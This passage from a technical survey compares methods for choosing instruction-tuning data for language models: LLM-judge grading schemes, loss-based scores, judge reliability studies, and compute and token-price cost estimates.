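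The paper also tested simpler versions of the mathematics score on the 1-billion-parameter model. With 10% of the data, selecting by the loss over the whole response gave 35.3% accuracy, random selection 35.9%, the reasoning loss alone 36.0%, and the combined score 36.3%. The differences were larger with 30% of the data, where the whole-response loss gave 36.5%, random selection 36.6%, the reasoning loss alone 39.0%, and the combined score 39.4%. The whole-response loss was no better than random selection with either amount of data, and most of the improvement at 30% came from scoring only the reasoning.

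## How an LLM judge selects data

An LLM judge grades examples against criteria that the developer writes in a prompt. By editing the prompt, the developer can use the same judge to select for accuracy in one project and brevity in another. How useful the grades are depends on the judge's knowledge, what the prompt includes, and how finely the judge distinguishes between examples.

### Grading with a prompt and a threshold

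*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic procedure. Its prompt gives ChatGPT the instruction, any accompanying input and the response, and asks it to rate the response's accuracy from 0 to 5. ChatGPT must write the score on the first line and an explanation below it. A language model generates text in order, so an explanation written after the score can't improve the score.

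If $G(x)$ is the grade of example $x$ and $\tau$ is a threshold, the chosen subset is

$$S=\{x\in D : G(x)\ge\tau\}.$$

After looking at the distribution of grades, Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ at 4.5, which kept 9,229 of the 52,002 Alpaca examples, or about 18%. A threshold of 4.0 kept about 39,000. ChatGPT graded in half points, so roughly 30,000 examples, more than half the pool, must have received exactly 4.0. The threshold therefore gives very little control over the size of the subset. The share kept also varies with the dataset. A threshold of 4.5 kept 2,996 of Dolly's 15,000 examples and 13,721 of the 52,000 in Alpaca-GPT-4.

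GPT-4 preferred the responses of LLaMA models trained on the 9,229 examples to those of models trained on the whole pool, but the smaller of the two models showed no advantage in writing code. The selection procedure does not ensure that every type of task stays well represented. It removed 88% of the programming examples, leaving 85 of 718, compared with 82% of the pool overall.

### Coarse grades and ties

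When Chen and colleagues used Claude 2 as the judge, it gave only whole-point grades, and they concluded that a five-point scale was too coarse for fine distinctions. Coarse grades matter most when the developer has a fixed budget. Suppose the budget allows three of the six invented examples below. The third column shows the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one.

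| Example | Grade | Probability-weighted grade | Distance from nearest neighbour | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.8 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| B | 4 | 4.4 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| C | 4 | 4.2 | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| D | 4 | 3.9 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| E | 4 | 3.6 | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| F | 2 | 2.3 | 0.70 | 3.1 |

The grade puts A in the subset and keeps F out, but B, C, D and E are tied for the other two places, so two thirds of the subset depends on how the tie is broken. Breaking it by the weighted grade adds B and C. Choosing the examples least like their neighbours adds D and E, and choosing those with the highest losses adds C and E.

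Real pools have the same problem. A developer who wanted 20,000 Alpaca examples could take the 9,229 with the top grades, but would then have to pick nearly 11,000 more from about 30,000 that all have the same grade. A description of how a judge chose the data is therefore incomplete without the tie-breaking rule.

### Grading several versions together

A judge makes finer distinctions when it compares similar examples in one prompt. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used such comparisons in DEITA, a method that scores instruction complexity and response quality separately. They took 2,000 Alpaca examples and had ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times, making it harder each time by, for example, adding a constraint or requiring more reasoning steps. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions together. It also rewrote the responses to be more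 helpful and detailed, and ranked and scored those versions in the same way.

Scoring examples together rather than separately made a large difference. ChatGPT rated the difficulty of four versions of a request for a birthday wish on a scale of 1 to 10. It gave them 8, 8, 7 and 8 when it rated them separately, and 1, 2, 4 and 6 when it rated them together. Four responses recommending a book about a political movement each got 4.5 for quality when graded separately, and 2, 3, 4 and 5 when graded together. But those responses make much the same recommendation, each in more words than the last, so the finer scores may partly reflect length.

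Liu, Zeng and colleagues then trained one 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to predict the complexity scores and another to predict the quality scores, and used them instead of ChatGPT to grade the rest of the pool. DEITA multiplies the two scores, which favours examples with balanced scores: 3.5 and 3.5 give 12.25, while 5 and 2 give 10. It then goes through the examples from highest to lowest product and skips any whose embedding is too close to that of an example already in the subset.

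The table shows the scores of 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades a model's conversational answers out of 10. Each model was trained on 6,000 examples, either from a fairly good pool of 300,000 or from a weaker pool of 100,000. Grading with ChatGPT was expensive, so it graded only a random 50,000 examples from each pool, and the table also gives results for the trained scorers on samples of that size.

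| Selection rule | Better pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| ChatGPT, complexity, 50,000 examples | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| Trained scorer, complexity, 50,000 examples | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| Trained scorer, complexity, whole pool | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| ChatGPT, quality, 50,000 examples | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Trained scorer, quality, 50,000 examples | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Trained scorer, quality, whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

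Separate grading by ChatGPT did worse than random choice in all four comparisons. The trained scorers did better than ChatGPT on samples of the same size, but in the better pool they only matched random choice until they were run on the whole pool. Much of their advantage there came from being practical to run at that scale. The full method, with both scores and the similarity check, reached 6.46 on the better pool. All these models date from 2023, and GPT-4 was the only evaluator in this test, so the exact scores matter less than the contrast between separate and joint grading.

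### Using the probabilities behind a grade

Another way to break ties is to look at how sure the judge is. Before a model writes a grade, it assigns a probability to each possible grade, and a written "4" hides whether that probability was 0.9 or 0.4. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SelectIT*, read these probabilities from pretrained LLaMA 2 models, without any outside judge. If $P_k$ is the probability of grade $k$, rescaled so that the grades from 1 to $K$ sum to 1, and $b$ is the most probable grade, the score is

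$$S_{\text{token}}=b\times\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|P_k-P_b\right|.$$

Since $P_b$ is the largest probability, the sum equals $KP_b-1$, so with five grades the score is $b(5P_b-1)/4$. An example whose most likely grade is 4 scores 3.0 if that grade has probability 0.8, but only 1.0 if it has probability 0.4.

This breaks the tie, but an example that gets a 2 with probability 0.9 scores 1.75 and so outranks the uncertain 4. The formula also ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other grades, although an example whose second most likely grade is 5 is surely more promising than one whose second most likely grade is 1.

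SelectIT adds two more steps that make the scores steadier. It repeats the grading with five differently worded prompts, averages the results and lowers the score if they vary widely. It then combines the scores from models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, weighted by size, so the largest supplies 78% of the final score. The method doesn't use ChatGPT, but it requires 15 forward passes per example.

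Liu, Liu and colleagues kept the top 20% of Alpaca-GPT-4. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model trained on this subset averaged 36.2 over six benchmarks, compared with 34.1 for the full pool and 34.8 for ChatGPT's selection. Selecting with the probability-based score alone gave an average of 34.5, so most of the gain came from the later steps.

A weighted average of the grades avoids the odd ranking. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, ask the judge for a grade on a finer scale, such as 100 points, and compute

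$$\bar S=\sum_k k\,P_k,$$

which they convert back to the original scale. They tested whether a judge's grades agree with its own choices when it compares two responses directly. With Llama-3.1-70B and ordinary five-point grades, the two conflicted in 23.3% of pairs, including pairs where the grades were equal but the judge preferred one response. With their method, the figure fell to 14.9%. For comparisons that end in a tie, one of their remedies is to use the judge's perplexity, so a loss-based statistic can settle what the judge's verdict leaves open.

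### Correcting rating errors without human labels

Finer grades can still be wrong. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) proposed DS2, which estimates how often a judge errs and then changes grades that look wrong. They had GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models rate 300,000 examples from 0 to 5 for properties such as rarity, complexity and informativeness. The smaller models gave a large share of the examples a 3.

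DS2 describes the errors with a transition matrix, whose entries are

$$T_{ij}=P(\text{the judge gives grade } j\mid\text{the true grade is } i).$$

A perfect judge's matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Nobody knows the true grades, so the method assumes that an example and its two nearest neighbours in embedding space share the same true grade. Under this assumption, if the judge gives the three examples different grades, at least one of those grades is wrong.

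A simplified case shows why this works. Suppose a judge labels examples only as good or bad and errs 10% of the time in both directions. Two neighbours that deserve the same label will receive the same label if the judge is right about both (probability 0.81) or wrong about both (0.01), so they should agree 82% of the time. A developer who observes 82% agreement can therefore infer an error rate of 10%, provided the judge is right more often than wrong, because an error rate of 90% would give the same agreement. DS2 has to handle six grades and unequal errors, so it solves a larger set of equations based on how often groups of three agree.

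DS2 then looks for the errors. Suppose the judge gives 1,000 examples a 5, and the estimates imply that 720 of those grades are correct. DS2 picks out the 280 examples whose grades agree least with their neighbours' grades, treats those grades as errors, and replaces them with grades based on the neighbours' grades. This tends to pull good examples down towards the most common grade, usually 3, so DS2 limits how many grades it changes. It then ranks examples by corrected grade and breaks ties in favour of examples that are unlike their neighbours.

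With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 10,000 examples selected to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, correction raised the average score on five benchmarks from 60.2 to 61.4. With the two smaller judges, it raised the average by 1.0 and 0.4 points. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples gave an average of 57.4. A gain of about a point is small for a single experiment, but correction also helped with the AlpaGasus and DEITA selection rules and with a second fine-tuned model.

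The method has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that neighbouring examples are equal in quality, which fails where accuracy matters most, because a right and a wrong answer to the same question can be close neighbours. Pang and colleagues reply that their grades also cover qualities besides accuracy and that a few violations average out over the pool. Second, the method treats the judge's errors on neighbouring examples as independent. If a judge overrates every long answer on some subject, the neighbours' grades match and the method misses the error.

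A low corrected grade doesn't prove that an example is worthless either. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same correction to the grades of about 300,000 examples, and they describe the corrected grades as estimates, not verified quality. They had GPT-4o-mini combine and rewrite the examples graded 0 to 2. Three models did better on average when fine-tuned on the 54,888 new examples than on the full pool. Some of that gain may come from GPT-4o-mini's writing, but the low-graded examples at least supplied usable topics and facts.

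### What a judge can detect and what it misses

The main argument for a judge is that it can find faults that don't make a text improbable. Suppose an instruction asks for a summary of at most 50 words and the response is an accurate summary of 120 words. Each token may be predictable, so the loss is low. IFD won't expose the fault either, because the article in the prompt makes the summary much more probable. A judge can compare the response with the request and detect that the summary is far too long.

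A judge can also recognise a fluent false claim, but only if it has the relevant knowledge. Pang and colleagues give the example of a question about which part of Donald Trump's body was injured by a gunshot in 2024. The response in the pool was that he had not been shot. GPT-4 gave this response a 5, while a human gave it a 1 because the gunshot had injured his ear. GPT-4's training data probably predated the shooting.

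Some faults depend on rules that no model could guess. For example, a company might forbid its assistant to recommend particular medicines. A response that recommends the right medicine can then have a low loss and a high accuracy grade, but still be unsuitable for the company's training data. A judge can catch this if its prompt contains the policy. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that standard judge templates have no place for the policy or system prompt that a model was meant to follow, so the developer has to add it.

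A judge usually doesn't account for how much the trainee already knows, and it gives an example the same score for every trainee. It would give the highest score to both a correct statement of France's capital and a correct proof of an obscure theorem, though most trainees would learn something only from the proof. DEITA's complexity score helps a little, but it estimates how hard an instruction is in general, not how hard it is for a particular model. The trainee's own loss measures this more directly, though style and errors also affect it.

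A developer can give the judge that information by having the trainee answer first. In *IterSelectTune*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) had the trainee, LLaMA 2, respond to instructions from the pool, then asked GPT-4 to score both its response and the pool's. If the trainee's response scored higher, they classed the instruction as easy and dropped it; otherwise, they classed it as hard. This method measures the gap between the trainee's responses and those in the data, but the trainee must write a full response to every instruction that GPT-4 assesses.

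To avoid doing this for all 120,000 examples, Song and colleagues labelled batches of 400 and trained a small classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the verdicts. The trainee did better overall with about 20% of the pool than with all of it. The classifier preserves the judge's information about the trainee but loses most of the judge's ability to find faults, because it reads only the instruction. It can't, for example, reject a hard instruction that comes with a bad response.

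### How reliable the verdicts are

A judge's reliability depends heavily on what the developer gives it. In October 2026, Kumar and colleagues reported tests on seven benchmarks in which they changed only the material in the judge's prompt. In one case, a user wanted to know what it typically costs to build another storey onto a home, and an assistant replied that its three retrieved passages didn't contain the answer. A judge that received only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it also received the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

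On a benchmark of claims about source documents, three judges had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges' scores were close even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. For a pool of summaries or answers based on documents, keeping the documents therefore helps more than paying for a more expensive judge. The judge doesn't need all of the text. In one test, a judge that received only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. General questions, like most of those in Alpaca, have no source document, so the judge must rely on its own knowledge.

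Judges are also inconsistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair in both orders. In a preliminary test of three smaller models, reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts for 25% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models of 2025, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where one model had written all six answers. Having the judge write its own criteria before comparing the answers reduced order-related inconsistency by 16%. People were also inconsistent on about a third of pairs in the complex tasks.

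These figures probably overstate the problem for data selection. AlpaGasus grades one example at a time, so it has no order of answers to reverse. DEITA's joint scoring and IterSelectTune's comparisons are still open to this kind of error. The difficult cases also involved answers of similar quality, and choosing the slightly worse of two good examples does little harm. Inconsistency matters more when the developer keeps a very small share of a pool in which most examples are about equally good.

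The most direct test of a judge is whether it removes the examples that people would remove. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, had Llama 3.1 70B rate question-answer pairs about two technical books from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and dropped every pair that scored below 10. Human experts had examined 100 of the pairs and found 24 ill-formed, meaning the question or answer was vague or incomplete, or made no sense without its context. The filter removed 17 of those 24 (about 71%).

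That figure doesn't show how many good pairs the filter also removed, but the other results allow a rough estimate. For the first book, the experts called 18% of their sample ill-formed, and the filter dropped 26% of all pairs. If it caught 71% of the ill-formed pairs, the ones it caught made up about 13% of all pairs, so about half of what it dropped was sound. For the second book, the experts called 30% ill-formed and the filter dropped 32%, so about a third of what it dropped was sound. Both estimates are very uncertain because the experts sampled only 50 pairs per book. The data was also meant for testing models, not training them. A developer with plenty of training data can lose some good pairs without much harm, unless the filter mostly removes the rare or difficult ones.

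### Cheaper judges

DEITA and IterSelectTune both use an expensive judge on a small sample, then train a cheaper model to imitate it. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with a method called INSPECTOR. Small language models are poor judges when asked for a grade, but their internal states may still contain the information needed to grade well.

To test this, the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answer mathematics and science questions. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, graded the answers from 1 to 5 on consistency with the problem, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. The researchers then ran the same grading prompts through small models, including Qwen3-1.7B, without having them generate any text. At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers. INSPECTOR typically averages these lists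 over the tokens, compresses the result and trains a simple classifier on it to predict DeepSeek-V3's grade. The training sets typically had fewer than 100 examples per grade.

The classifiers' F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was about 80% to 90% for separating high grades from low ones, but only 50% to 60% for predicting the exact grade. On most tasks, the classifiers scored more than 20 points higher than the same small models' written grades.

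Li and colleagues then used the classifiers for Qwen3-1.7B to select training data for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Each answer scored from 0 to 5, with one point for each quality the classifiers rated highly. They trained the model on the top 10% of answers, then the top 20%, and so on. Selecting by these scores worked about as well as selecting by DeepSeek-V3's own grades, and both methods generally beat random selection, apart from some dips at intermediate sizes. With only six possible scores, many answers tied, so their exact ranking can't have mattered much. The experiment covers only questions with checkable answers, where a developer has other ways to find mistakes.

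This makes the distinction between low-compute selection and judging less clear. INSPECTOR needs one forward pass through a small model for each grading prompt, which is the same kind of computation as a loss. It differs from a loss in using the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities, and in learning from a judge's grades. The large judge is therefore still necessary. In the experiment, DeepSeek-V3 graded every answer, and the classifiers then learned from a small sample with equal numbers of each grade. With a larger pool, a developer could have the judge grade only part of it, as long as that part contained enough examples of every grade.

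The small classifier also inherits the judge's mistakes, and it may fail on material unlike its training sample. If the developer changes the criteria, for instance by adopting a new policy, a large judge needs only a new prompt, but the classifier has to be retrained on a new sample graded by the judge.

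## What each method costs

Researchers usually measure computation in FLOPs, or floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), because the count doesn't depend on hardware or prices.

### Counting from first principles

A forward pass through a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ FLOPs per token, because each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters and takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about $6N$ FLOPs per token. Yin and Rush's fuller count for Llama 2 models was only 12% to 20% higher. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, $N$ is the number used.

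Suppose the pool holds $D$ tokens and the trainee does the scoring. One forward pass over the pool costs $2ND$. Training on 5% of the pool for two epochs (passes over the data) costs

$$6N\times 0.05D\times 2=0.6ND,$$

so scoring costs more than three times as much as the training it is meant to save. The total is $2.6ND$. Two epochs on the whole pool would cost $12ND$, so the same compute would train on a random 22% of the pool. Under a compute budget, the chosen 5% has to beat a random subset more than four times its size. Longer training makes this easier, because the developer scores the pool only once. With ten epochs, the chosen 5% would compete with a random 8%.

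A judge ten times the trainee's size takes $20ND$ FLOPs to process the pool, which is more than two epochs of training on all of it. At that ratio, a judge can't save compute in a single run, however well it chooses, so it is worth using only if it produces a better model.

The judge also has to read its instructions and write a reply. If examples average 400 tokens, the grading prompt adds 200 and the reply takes 10, the judge processes 610 tokens per example and the compute rises to about $30ND$. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a grade, the compute is $80ND$. Writing tokens also takes longer than reading the same number, because the model must produce them one after another.

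The table applies this arithmetic to rules from the previous sections, for a trainee with 7 billion parameters. It leaves out prompts and replies. The last column shows what share of the pool, drawn at random, the developer could train on for two epochs with the compute needed to score the pool and train on the best 5%.

| Selection rule | Scoring cost | Equivalent random subset |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 5% |
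| IFD computed with GPT-2 | 0.07ND | 6% |
| Loss under the trainee | 2ND | 22% |
| IFD computed with the trainee | up to 4ND | up to 38% |
| DEITA's two trained scorers | 4ND | 38% |
| DavIR | at least 10ND | at least 88% |
| Judge with 70 billion parameters | 20ND | 172% |
| SelectIT with all three models | 129ND | 1,076% |

Loss-based rules differ from one another in compute almost as much as they differ from an LLM judge. DavIR needs a lot of compute because it fine-tunes a model on the entire pool before selecting anything. SelectIT needs no outside judge, but its 15 passes per example take more than six times as much compute as a single pass through a 70-billion-parameter judge.

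### Yin and Rush's cost model

This arithmetic gives the size of the random subset that a selection rule must beat, but only experiments can show whether the rule beats it. Yin and Rush ran the most thorough test, training more than 600 models. Their data pool held about 96 million tokens from four public datasets. They trained for one epoch on between 2.5% and 100% of this pool and repeated each run with three to five random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter model always computed the perplexities and gradients, even when the model being trained was larger.

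The next table gives their estimates of how much compute selection used. The last three columns compare each estimate with the compute for one epoch of training on the whole pool, based on their figures for FLOPs per token.

| Method | Selection cost in FLOPs | 7B trainee | 13B trainee | 70B trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 1 × 10⁸ | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Embedding similarity | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
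| Perplexity | 1.53 × 10¹⁸ | 34% | 18% | 3% |
| Gradients | 8.27 × 10¹⁸ | 184% | 98% | 17% |

Computing the gradient method's scores takes nearly as much compute as training a 7-billion-parameter model for two epochs on the full dataset, but only as much as a sixth of an epoch for a 70-billion-parameter model.

Yin and Rush describe the trade-off with a formula for performance after selecting and training on $k$ examples:

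$$P(k)=P_0+(\bar P-P_0)\left(1-\exp\left(-\lambda\,\frac{C(k)}{C(|D|)}\right)\right).$$

Here $P_0$ is the performance before fine-tuning, and $\bar P$ is the maximum performance, which every method reaches with the full pool. $C(k)$ is the total compute for selection and training, and $C(|D|)$ is the compute for training on the full pool. The parameter $\lambda$ measures how quickly a method's performance improves with compute.

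One simulation sets $\lambda$ to 5 for random choice, 10 for word matching, 40 for perplexity and 80 for gradients. When the trainee computes the perplexities itself, scoring takes as much compute as a third of an epoch of training. By the formula, using that compute to train on data chosen by word matching would achieve $1-e^{-10/3}$, or 96%, of the possible gain before the perplexity method starts training. If the trainee is ten times the size of the scoring model, scoring takes only a thirtieth of an epoch's compute. Word matching would have reached 28% of the possible gain by then, so the perplexity method could still overtake it.

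They then fitted the formula to the results for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter trainees and extrapolated. Perplexity should be worth its compute once the trainee is about five times the size of the scoring model, and gradients once it is about ten times the size. The fivefold figure corresponds to a trainee of about 35 billion parameters, a size they didn't train. In their 70-billion-parameter runs, both methods did better than the ones that need less compute, which fits the prediction but doesn't show where the threshold is. Perplexity also had an advantage because its selection rule varied by task. The rule kept examples from the middle of the ranking for MMLU and those with the highest perplexity for BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and a developer with a new task wouldn't know in advance which to use.

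The study did not test an LLM judge, so applying its results to judges is an inference. At the fivefold threshold, perplexity scoring uses about 7% of the compute needed for one epoch of training on the full pool. A judge that chose examples no better than perplexity would have to be less than a fifth of the trainee's size, and even smaller because it must also process a grading prompt. A judge that chose better examples could be larger. Gradient-based selection was worthwhile at 17% of an epoch's compute, which is enough to run the pool once through a judge about half the trainee's size. Developers usually pick a judge larger than the trainee, which is hard to justify on compute alone if they use its grades only once.

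The formula has two weaknesses. It gives every method the same maximum performance, so it can't represent a subset that beats the full pool, which is the main benefit a judge might offer. It also includes scoring in $C(k)$, so read literally, it predicts some improvement from scoring alone, before any training. Yin and Rush let $P_0$ and $\bar P$ vary between methods when fitting the curves, which may compensate for these weaknesses.

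### Selection time in practice

Some researchers measure time instead of FLOPs. In *LAMDAS* (AAAI 2026), Wu, Yu and colleagues plotted each method's gain over full-data training against the time it took to select the data. They fitted a regression line to all the methods and treated distance above it as a sign of a good trade-off. Their own method came out best. It is related to the loss-based scores because it learns a short prefix that represents a small trusted dataset and keeps the examples that the prefix makes more probable.

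In the fine-tuning test on code, each method chose 750,000 of 1.8 million examples. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters averaged 44.6 with LAMDAS, 42.9 with a gradient method, 41.4 with DEITA and 35.0 with random choice, compared with 37.3 for the full pool. DEITA, whose trained scorers imitate a judge, achieved a good part of the large gains from selection. The fine-tuning results don't include perplexity, so they don't show whether a plain loss would have done as well. Perplexity was tested only in continued pretraining on code, where selecting by a rule that favoured predictable text averaged 31.1, against 33.6 for DEITA and 29.6 for random choice.

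The time axis has problems too. An earlier version, *LAMDAS* (2025), lists the seconds each method needed for 100 examples:

| Method | Seconds per 100 examples | Size of scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| DSIR (word statistics) | 1.4 | none |
| TSDS (embeddings) | 1.8 | 161 million |
| LAMDAS | 5 | 0.5 billion |
| DEITA | 6 | 7 billion |
| DsDm (estimated influence) | 7 | 0.5 billion |
| LESS (gradients) | 12.5 | 0.5 billion |
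| Perplexity | 15 | 7 billion |
| Nuggets (one-shot prompting) | 2,100 | 7 billion |

LAMDAS and the gradient method used a scoring model one fourteenth the size of the one used for perplexity, which explains part of the difference in time. Nuggets took 140 times as long as the next slowest method. If the line was fitted to raw seconds, Nuggets largely determined its slope, and the other methods were so close together on the time axis that their distance from the line mostly reflected their accuracy.

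The entry for perplexity is also odd, because perplexity took more than twice as long as DEITA even though it needs one pass through a 7-billion-parameter model and DEITA needs two. *Entropy Law* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2024; a different Yin from the one who worked with Rush) reports the opposite order. On a pool of 300,000 examples, perplexity took eight or nine hours and DEITA took 21, roughly in line with the number of passes. Differences in software and batch size can evidently outweigh a factor of two in FLOPs, so a developer should time a method on a small sample before relying on either study.

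*Entropy Law* also gave every method the same number of training tokens. Mistral-7B scored 6.85 on MT-Bench with random data, which took ten seconds to select. It scored 6.89 with perplexity and 6.82 with DEITA, so the extra hours of selection brought essentially no improvement. Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern, scoring 7.16 with random data, 7.09 with perplexity and 7.11 with DEITA. Both models date from 2023 and 2024, and the data pool was already of fairly high quality, which left little for a selection method to remove.

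In the same experiment, the examples DEITA chose for Mistral-7B averaged 2,048 tokens, while random examples averaged 976. Longer examples take more compute to train on, which selection times don't include. If the budget had been a fixed number of examples, training on DEITA's choices would have taken about twice as much compute as training on random ones. The examples chosen by perplexity averaged 981 tokens, so they would have added almost no compute.

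### Smaller scoring models

The most direct reply to the argument about compute is that the scoring model can be much smaller than the trainee. If GPT-2 does the scoring, even the two passes that IFD requires take about 1/28 of the compute of one pass through a 7-billion-parameter trainee. For the same total compute, the chosen 5% then has to beat a random 6% instead of a random 22%.

The saving in time may be much smaller. In *Entropy Law*, the version of IFD with a lightweight scoring model took 14 hours, longer than perplexity. Yin and colleagues don't explain why, but one possible reason is that feeding a tiny model one example at a time can leave most of the hardware idle. Methods that measure what suits the particular model being trained, such as GRAPE and DavIR, also lose much of their purpose if another model does the scoring.

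Judges can be small too. *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge called Ask-LLM on web text for pretraining. The prompt asks whether a passage contains informative signal for training a language model, and the score is the probability of the answer "yes". The judge doesn't generate any text, so grading takes one forward pass over the passage and the prompt, which is about as much compute as calculating perplexity with a model of the same size.

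At equal size, Ask-LLM gave better training data than a filter that kept the passages with the lowest perplexity. Even its second-smallest judge beat perplexity filters of every size at most subset sizes. That judge took 0.76 accelerator-hours to score the data, about 3% of the 24 needed to train the larger of the study's two models. The study pretrained T5 models, an older design, so the accuracy result may not carry over to fine-tuning. The compute result should, because it depends only on the size of the judge and the number of tokens. Judging takes a lot of compute mainly when the judge is large or has to write out its reasoning.

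### Reusing scores

A judge's grade describes the example and not the trainee, so a developer can pay for it once and use it for every later model. Sachdeva and colleagues work through a case in which a judge took 10 accelerator-hours to score the data and ordinary training took 24. They estimate conservatively that the selected data allows 44% less training for the same performance, which gives a total of

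$$0.56\times 24+10\approx 23.4$$

accelerator-hours. The first model therefore saves almost nothing. A second model trained with the same scores costs only 13.4 hours, so the two together take 37 hours instead of 48.

Using the judge saved nearly as much compute in the first pretraining run as scoring the data required, because pretraining is long. The models trained on 524 billion tokens from a pool of 184 billion, or nearly three epochs, and the developer scores the pool only once. Fine-tuning on a small subset involves much less training, so the judge can save much less compute.

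By the earlier arithmetic, a judge ten times the trainee's size uses $20ND$ of compute once to score the pool, plus $0.6ND$ to train each model on the chosen 5%. Recomputing the loss for each trainee uses $2.6ND$ per model, including training. The totals are equal after ten models, and from then on the judge uses less compute. More generally, a judge $m$ times the trainee's size breaks even with a recomputed loss after $m$ trainees, or somewhat later once its prompt is counted. A laboratory that fine-tunes dozens of models on one pool could easily reach that point, but someone adapting a single model won't.

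Loss scores can sometimes be reused, although this comparison assumes that they have to be recomputed. Sachdeva and colleagues compared the perplexity rankings of five T5 models on 500,000 passages. The smallest and largest models' rankings had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.63, which means they put about 82% of pairs in the same order. Versions of the two largest models agreed less when used as Ask-LLM judges, with a correlation of 0.42, or about 71% of pairs. A developer can therefore often reuse perplexities within a family of models trained on the same text. Reuse is riskier across families, or after the trainee has already learned much of the pool.

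An LLM judge's grades stay valid when the model being fine-tuned changes, but the pool has to be graded again if company policy or the standard for a good response changes.

Gradient scores fall between the two. Most of the compute goes into calculating gradients over the pool, but these can be reused for several target tasks, because only the comparison with each task's validation set changes. In Yin and Rush's tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the gradient method matched the most efficient methods when they divided the gradient computation among 10 tasks, and beat them at 20. With a 13-billion-parameter model on IFEval, it matched them at two tasks and beat them at five.

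### What a judge costs in money

Most developers use a provider's model as the judge and pay by the token. Providers don't usually publish the size of their models, so FLOP counts are little help in estimating the bill. For a pool of one million examples with the lengths used above (400 tokens of text, 200 of grading prompt and a reply of either 10 or 1,000 tokens), the judge reads 600 million tokens and writes either 10 million or 1 billion.

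The next table uses November 2026 prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. It applies the half-price rates that both companies offer for work that isn't urgent, since grading a pool can wait.

| Judge | Price per million tokens, read / written | Grade only | 1,000-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.05 / $0.25 | $32.50 | $280 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $1 / $5 | $650 | $5,600 |
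| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $1,300 | $11,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $4 / $20 | $2,600 | $22,400 |

The choice of judge can change the cost by a factor of 80, and asking the judge for long reasoning multiplies it by about nine. OpenAI is phasing out the half-price service for GPT-6 Luna. With OpenAI's 40% discount for requests that can wait eight hours, the first figure would be $39.

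For comparison, suppose the trainee has 8 billion parameters and the developer rents a processor that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second for $3 an hour. Computing the loss over this pool would take about nine hours and cost $27. Training on 5% of the pool for two epochs would cost $8, and training on all of it would cost $160. Using the cheapest judge would therefore cost about the same as using the trainee's own loss. With equal compute budgets, the judge's selection would be compared with a random 25% of the pool, and the loss-based selection with a random 22%. Using the most expensive judge, with only grades as output, would cost 16 times as much as training on the whole pool.

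In 2024, Xia and colleagues considered judges impractical for pools of a million examples. At current prices, grading even the 5.8 million examples that Ivison and colleagues collected would cost about $190 with one of the cheapest models, assuming the same lengths. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to leave judges out of a large experiment. But a better judge can cost 20 or 80 times as much, so it makes sense to check first whether a cheap one grades well enough.

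Long grading prompts don't have to be expensive either. If a developer adds a 5,000-token company policy to every request, the judge reads another 5 billion tokens, which would cost $10,000 with Claude Opus 5.5 at the half-price rate. Anthropic charges 5% of the normal price when the model rereads recently stored text, so the policy would cost about $500 if nearly every request used the stored copy.

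### When good data is scarcer than compute

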